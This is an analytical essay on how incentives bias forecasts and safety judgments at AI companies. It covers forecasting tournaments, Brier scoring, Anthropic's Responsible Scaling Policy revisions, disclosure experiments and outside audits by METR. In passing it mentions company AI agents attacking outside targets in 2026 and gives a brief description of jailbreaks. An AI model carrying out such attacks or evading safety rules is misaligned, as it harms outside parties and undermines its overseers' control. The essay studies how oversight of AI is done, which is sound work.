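| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Trials registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
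| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, almost half could have reported a success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Other changes around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less room to help, and the institute's own staff became directly involved in most trials. Because researchers had registered all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these changes. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations but don't claim that registration caused the drop. For example, about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods, so later treatments were no more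 likely to be compared with another active treatment.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, however, reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs favored the drug as often as unregistered ones. One explanation it offers is that sponsors registered their most promising trials early. Registration probably makes it harder to switch outcomes, but researchers can still choose a favorable question at the start. The fall from 57 to 8 percent is too large to attribute to registration alone.

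### The Brier score

A forecast that something is "likely" is compatible with any outcome, so a forecaster has to give a probability. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have scored better by always saying 50 percent.

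The score rewards honesty. Suppose an analyst privately thinks an event is 70 percent likely but says 95 percent to sound confident. Her expected score is

0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725

If she says 70 percent, it is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

The exaggeration worsens her score by 0.0625 on average, which is the square of the 25 points (0.25) she added. If wishful thinking has already raised her private estimate from 50 to 70 percent, she won't notice anything wrong. But over many questions, the events she calls 70 percent likely will happen only half the time, and everyone will be able to see it. This assumes that she cares about her score, and a chief executive raising billions of dollars may prefer to sound confident.

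### Three questions about a pause

"A pause would cause a sudden jump" gives no date, no size for the jump and no definition of a pause. Its proponents expect chips to pile up while developers cannot use them for larger training runs. Three questions could test parts of that story:

1. **Supply.** Will the world's AI computing capacity at least triple during 2027? The judge uses Epoch AI's first estimate after the year ends, and voids the question if none appears by June 30, 2028.
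2. **One company.** If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind suspends all training meant to produce a stronger model for at least three months, starting before the end of 2027, will its next flagship model be back on trend? The judge draws a straight line through the company's last four flagship models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and checks whether the new model is on or above it. If several companies stop, the first one counts. If none does, or no new model appears by the end of 2028, the question is void.
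3. **A legal limit.** If a cap on the size of training runs binds American developers for at least a year and ends by December 31, 2030, will someone complete a run more than eight times as large as any earlier one within a year of its end? Eightfold again serves as the line between resuming the old pace and catching up. The judge uses Epoch AI's estimates, and voids the question if no such cap has ended by the deadline.

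The probabilities here are invented.

| Question | Proponent | Critic | Proponent's score if yes / if no | Critic's score if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 80% | 60% | 0.04 / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.36 |
| One company | 70% | 35% | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.12 |
| A legal limit | 65% | 20% | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.04 |

If capacity triples, one company stops for four months and its next model falls below the line, and no government imposes a cap, the proponent averages 0.27 on the two questions that count and the critic averages 0.14. The critic does better, and the proponent does slightly worse than someone who said 50 percent both times. If there had also been a cap, followed by a run ten times as large as any before it, the proponent would be ahead, with an average of 0.22 to the critic's 0.31. Three questions are too few to show who has better judgment, but by answering them each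 side commits to admitting particular mistakes.

The wording of the second question matters because a partial pause can look like a full one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. If the question did not say "all training," a proponent could count that as a pause, and a critic could say that OpenAI had only changed what it was training.

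### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. It later recruited the skeptics for its 2023 adversarial collaboration from the tournament's participants. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 forecasters, but also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the counts of 80 and 89 are probably reversed.

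Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

Nobody can score those answers for decades, so for questions about the years after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who did this well gave lower estimates of the risk. This may mean that the best forecasters worry least, although superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, and they are a small group whose members often discuss forecasts together. Where motivated reasoning is a concern, reciprocal scoring is a poor substitute for scoring accuracy, because people can do well by knowing what their peers think even if their peers are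 wrong.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how little both groups had expected of AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
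| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, those probabilities would earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, both terrible.

The same review found that both groups made the opposite mistake on clean energy, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

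A reader who ignored insiders in 2022 and trusted people with no stake would have been badly surprised by AI. Having no stake in the answer removes one source of error, but it doesn't give someone knowledge of the subject. These results don't show that insiders are reliable in general. The hydrogen forecasts suggest that experts may expect too much of their own field, but in AI high expectations happened to be correct.

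Outsiders can also forecast accurately over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most median forecasts for 2025 were close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected the best AI to score 40 percent, and it scored 40.7. Their largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

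### Company staff, academics and superforecasters

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to a comparison by employer. It has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys, with answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

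Differences between these four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. If working in the AI industry strongly inflated people's expectations, the industry group should have predicted faster progress than the economists. But only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had been far more optimistic than the rest, the group's median might have moved only a little. Staff of the top AI labs also made up 18 percent of the people invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, but that helps only if the staff who answered resemble those who didn't. So the panel provides some evidence against a large effect of working in the industry, but very little about the effect of working at a frontier company.

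The leaders of these companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than most of the panel expected.

The panel's own forecasts have aged quickly:

- In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The set was small, however, and a commenter pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15.
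- In spring 2026, the median expert expected that by December AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before that survey had even ended, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.
- In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Anthropic's unreleased model proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026.

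Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts did. One would hope for this from people who have no position to defend and are used to having their forecasts scored, but they had also started with lower estimates and so had more room to raise them.

### What company leaders predicted

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts expected somewhat slower progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. The finding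 suits Todd's own view, since Todd writes a newsletter about AGI and argued in 2025 that it might arrive by 2030. But the article also reports Todd's own misses, including a forecast that AI had a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher picture. By September it had graded five well-known predictions and counted four misses, including one each by Amodei, Altman and Musk. This is compatible with Todd's account, because a prediction that comes true in 15 months instead of six is a miss on a strict ledger but nearly right by Todd's reckoning. The ledger is also meant to log the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

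The ledger's verdicts show why forecasts need probabilities and agreed grading rules. Its only hit is AI's gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, from a bet between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 percent or more and Christiano at 8 percent, so Yudkowsky won, though his forecast allowed for the medal being fairly unlikely. One of the misses is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. The ledger grades it by whether the number of radiologists fell, which Hinton did not predict in the words it quotes, so graders can reinterpret a claim after the event as easily as its author can.

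#### Amodei on coding

In March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) changed this "may" to "will."

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. In September 2025, when the six months were up, he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later he called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said, when the interviewer pressed him, that it held on many teams but "not uniformly." Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that the real figure was about half at the time, counting only code that staff had merged into the company's shared codebase.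 Redwood is a safety organization, and the article's author thinks there is a substantial chance of an AI takeover, so he had no obvious reason to play down AI's progress.

The figure has since risen. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, put it at 80 percent of production code in June 2026, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put it at 90 percent in November. If these figures are comparable, reaching 90 percent took between 15 and 20 months, not the three to six Amodei had forecast. Redwood Research's guess of 9 to 15 months was also too early.

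The article reads Amodei's words as roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months. On that reading, and counting only Anthropic, his Brier score is 0.42. Someone who had said 20 percent would have scored 0.04. The twelve-month prediction can't be scored, because "may" is compatible with either result. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year later by a blogger who had expected to laugh at the forecast, concludes that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but was wrong mainly in putting it too simply. Different graders have therefore called the same forecast "absolutely true," nearly right and a miss. Naming the company and the measure in March 2025 would have prevented most of this disagreement.

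#### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced more specific goals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* describes them as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information attributes the dated prediction to Pachocki, who appeared with Altman.

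On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements." It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also disclosed that a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

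By that definition OpenAI probably did succeed, and on time, which counts in its leaders' favor. It is harder to say how much, because OpenAI gave no probability for the goal, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score, and it also judged the result itself. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI used its own definition and measurements. For its March 2028 goal, OpenAI could publish a list of research tasks now, state how likely it thinks it is to succeed, and let someone else judge the results.

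### Where forecasts stop helping

Developers can influence the outcomes they predict. OpenAI could direct staff and computing power toward its intern, and Anthropic could raise Claude's share of its code by asking engineers to use Claude for everything. As Redwood Research notes, AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, so the share can rise much faster than productivity. When a company can make a forecast come true simply by ordering it, the result is little evidence of how well the company can predict the future. Companies have less control over whether forecasts about rivals, regulators or their own accidents come true.

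Those are also the forecasts that leaders seldom publish. Amodei and Altman have given dates for what their models will be able to do, which interests investors. Neither gave a probability in advance that his company's agents would attack outside targets in 2026. The choice of questions can even reverse what forecasts appear to show. In a 2023 analysis of 69 settled questions about AI, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on other measures. Someone could pick questions from that set to argue that forecasters expect too little progress or too much.

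Strategic claims are harder still to check, because most of them concern policies that nobody has tried. If no government caps training runs, nobody will learn the answer to the third question about a pause. Nobody will observe how the field would have developed if Anthropic had stayed a generation behind, either. But a company can at least forecast the effects of the policy it chose. Anthropic, for example, could say before January what it expects its six-week training delay to achieve for security and alignment, and report afterward whether the delay achieved it.

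Even an excellent record on timelines doesn't show that someone's strategy is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risk. Yudkowsky and Amodei both expected AI to become very powerful, but Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence, while Amodei is trying to build it safely before anyone else. If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2028, both can say they predicted it. That would give a reader good reason to trust their next forecast about capabilities, but it wouldn't help the reader choose between their plans.

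## Binding commitments, disclosure and outside reviewers

A company can also change the conditions under which its people reason. It can bind itself to a rule before anyone knows what the company will have to give up to follow it, tell readers who gains from an argument, or let outsiders check its conclusions. Anthropic and the people around it have tried all three since 2023.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

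The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company would pause if a model was going to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that later adopted similar policies. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also built on these policies.

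Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to allow lowering its own safeguards if a rival was passing a capability threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate.

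The table draws on the version history that Anthropic (2026) publishes and on Williams and Freund's analysis.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties capability levels to safeguards, with a pause if they aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the escape clause and requires tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two |
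| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to resist sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and says that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
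| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 followed in July 2026.

Anthropic sometimes made changes that brought its rules closer to its conduct. In October 2024 it voluntarily disclosed that it had broken the letter of its policy several times in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It began tracking the missing techniques, but it responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed between rounds. The rule change on insiders came in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 protections into effect.

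Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but no longer promised to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models became a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, the company promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which would also cover models it used only internally if they posed significant extra risk. It published a roadmap of safety goals that it called "ambitious but achievable" and not binding. It also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

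Anthropic's main justification was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

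### Karnofsky's testimony

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began pushing for the new version the next month. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old policy worked when it set a hard target that staff could reach and did harm when the target was out of reach.

Karnofsky's example of success is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Blocking jailbreaks for questions about chemical and biological weapons required work from many departments that had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without something like the RSP, because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal.

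The next levels implied a need to protect models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defenses in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

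This affected how they judged their own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky expected the declaration to bring little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself.

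He also thinks the original plan assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused when the evidence was this unclear would probably look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

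Karnofsky could observe the pressure firsthand, and admitting it embarrasses his employer, so his testimony is strong evidence that the pressure existed. His testimony is weaker evidence for his remedy, because removing the pause commitment gave Anthropic more freedom. Someone could accept everything he says about the pressure and still conclude that Anthropic should have kept the commitment and let outsiders do the measuring.

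Karnofsky's account of the policy's purpose has also shifted in emphasis. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he described his work as designing early warnings backed by "precommitments" to have protections in place or to pause until they were. In 2026 he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He may always have seen the threat of a pause mainly as a way to speed up safety work and influence regulation. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of Anthropic who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Karnofsky's comments to him were consistent, unlike those of many other employees.

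### Whether commitments restrain bias or move it

On one view, a commitment restrains motivated reasoning because people make it before they know what they will have to give up to keep it. When a dangerous model is almost ready to sell, clever staff can think of many reasons to proceed, but if a rule was adopted years earlier, no one has to evaluate them.

The other view is that a commitment moves the bias into the measurements. Once a company has committed to pause at a threshold, its staff can still argue about whether the model has reached it. Suppose a model would score 110 on a test with a threshold of 100. The testers have to make five judgment calls, such as which tasks to count, how hard to push the model and what to do with ambiguous results. If each call is defensible but lowers the score by 3 percent, the model scores about 94 and the company doesn't pause. Drug companies can bias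 a trial in much the same way without falsifying any data.

Anthropic's history contains evidence for both views. The work on jailbreaks supports the first, as does the decision in May 2025 to activate protections when the evidence was unclear. An episode in February 2026 is closer to the second. At the time, the policy had a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

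The commitments seem to have worked as long as the company could comply without much sacrifice. When compliance threatened to stop its main business, the company faced pressure to change first the assessments and then the policy itself.

If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's assessments, removing it should have made the company more willing to report bad news. Some evidence suggests that it did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed this 11-month gap in filtering and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

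Anthropic was less candid in the same report about how much AI was speeding up AI research. The new policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that the private version added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private one. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. A company can therefore present its findings selectively even when a threshold no longer triggers a pause.

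*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic declared on November 10, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold, and that it based the decision on what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A similar threshold in the old policy would have required the defenses that Karnofsky considered unachievable, so his theory predicts that Anthropic would find the declaration easier to make under the new policy. But METR had published its own assessment of the acceleration five days earlier, and companies face legal liability if they mislead investors in a prospectus. Either could also have prompted the declaration.

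### Broken promises and cheaper ones

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that announcing the change in advance was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but objects that people had relied on the policy. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Mowshowitz also quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

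Anthropic gained from this impression. Researchers worried about AI could feel better about working there, and the company had an answer for critics who said it was racing. Hubinger maintains that he was saying only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, concedes more. He prefers the new policy, but says that many employees had made the old one sound much more ironclad than it turned out to be, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement." He includes himself in that criticism, so his admission counts against both him and his employer.

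Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has intentions rather than commitments. He has promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay a training run by at least six weeks, which is the first serious candidate for such a pause. The delay shows that Anthropic will give something up without a rule forcing it to, though the company chose when to stop and for how long.

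Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because using the clause would have rewarded the company for claiming that its models added little risk. But they think it could have kept more promises that demanded little of it, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company which says competition prevents it from being careful should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026, made nine months after the company dropped its commitment, partly answer this criticism.

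### OpenAI's promises on audits and profits

In its February 2023 essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that it would say more later that year. It also pointed to its cap on shareholder returns, which limited its first investors to 100 times their money. It said the cap removed the incentive to pursue profit without limit and risk deploying something catastrophic.

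OpenAI has partly kept the first promise. METR tested GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023 and has tested later models, as have Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States. But OpenAI decided who tested its models and how much time they had, and the testers could not block a release. METR disclosed in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. This testing is useful, but an auditor normally has more independence.

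OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop its profit cap and move to ordinary shares, and it completed the change that October. Its nonprofit parent kept about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its directors. Altman said a cap had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. SoftBank had also made part of a large investment depend on the restructuring.

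Both companies cited competition when they dropped a commitment, but competition was also the main reason to want the commitments. A promise that lasts only until rivals appear does little to restrain a company in a race. Neither change shows that the leaders were insincere in 2023, but a reader should put little weight on a voluntary promise that the company can revoke once it becomes hard to keep.

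### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a pause. In a 2023 essay, Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, recommended scaling policies as a compromise between people who disagreed about AI's dangers. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development. Readers who know about the investments can weigh these two positions differently, because the recommended policies let both companies continue, while a global pause would probably have lowered the value of his family's shares.

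Disclosure can also backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which students estimated how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then suggest a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high.

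| Adviser's pay depended on | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | about $16.50 |
| A high guess | No | about $20 |
| A high guess | Yes | about $24 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off. The researchers suggest that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or may have expected a discount and inflated their figures to offset it.

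An essay on AI strategy differs from a jar of coins because its author has a reputation to lose and readers can check many of its claims. But like the estimators, readers who learn that the author owns shares still don't know how far to adjust for bias. If an Anthropic employee with a declared stake puts the chance that a pause would backfire at 70 percent, the unbiased figure could be 65 or 40.

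Disclosure works better when it leads someone to remove the conflict. In a later study, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. Karnofsky, for example, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 partly because, he said, his marriage made any confusion about his role in its grants a significant problem. But he remained on its board for a time, and less than a year later he went to work for Anthropic.

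When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he tried to limit an unavoidable conflict of interest with safeguards covering his equity and his public writing. Staff replied that a person's social surroundings distort judgment more than equity does. They may be right, since Spamann's law students became biased with no money at stake, but the belief is also comfortable for people who own shares. If they are right, limiting equity addresses the smaller problem, and someone in Carlsmith's position should worry more about losing touch with friends who think the company shouldn't exist, because freedom to publish helps only if he still has disagreements to write about.

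### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on outside reviewers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years and published the results in 2013. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system with several changes:

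- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59 percent did. A passing grade barely changed the odds that a plant was over the limit. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 plants that passed were over the limit, or 56 percent, compared with 59 percent of all plants.

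Across all the pollutants in the study, about 29 percent of ordinary audit readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the arrangement rather than their character or skill. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

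Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the old auditors were lying or fooling themselves, though the many readings just below the limit suggest deliberate falsification. Random assignment and central payment remove the reason to please a client, so they should help whether or not auditors know they are biased.

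### Reviews of AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's outside reviews have become much more thorough. In October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

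The table compares METR's reviews with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The plant | Chance | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors, with free use of models from Anthropic |
| Who repeats the work? | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, at some plants | Nobody |
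| Who controls what readers see? | The auditor reports to the regulator | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact |

METR's funding is closer to the reformed system, and METR has criticized a company that gives it access. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) wrote in its review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR depends on companies for access, so this criticism is strong evidence of its independence.

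Outside reviewers may have conflicts of interest that aren't obvious. Karnofsky says Anthropic had not yet committed to regular outside review partly because its employees could become major donors to potential reviewers and many share social circles with them. Accenture has a different conflict, since a harsh report could hurt its own sales. It entered a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell businesses help with Claude.

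Control over publication varies between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight.

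The review of AI's effect on research, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was much more thorough. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

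Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it withheld information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since details of how to train better models would help competitors, but redaction also lets an interested party decide what the public may see. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they would not learn from an ordinary company report.

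Outside access can reveal uncertainty that the public would not learn about from a company's published report alone, as METR's separate verdict on Anthropic's August Risk Report shows. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but they consider it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking they had not.

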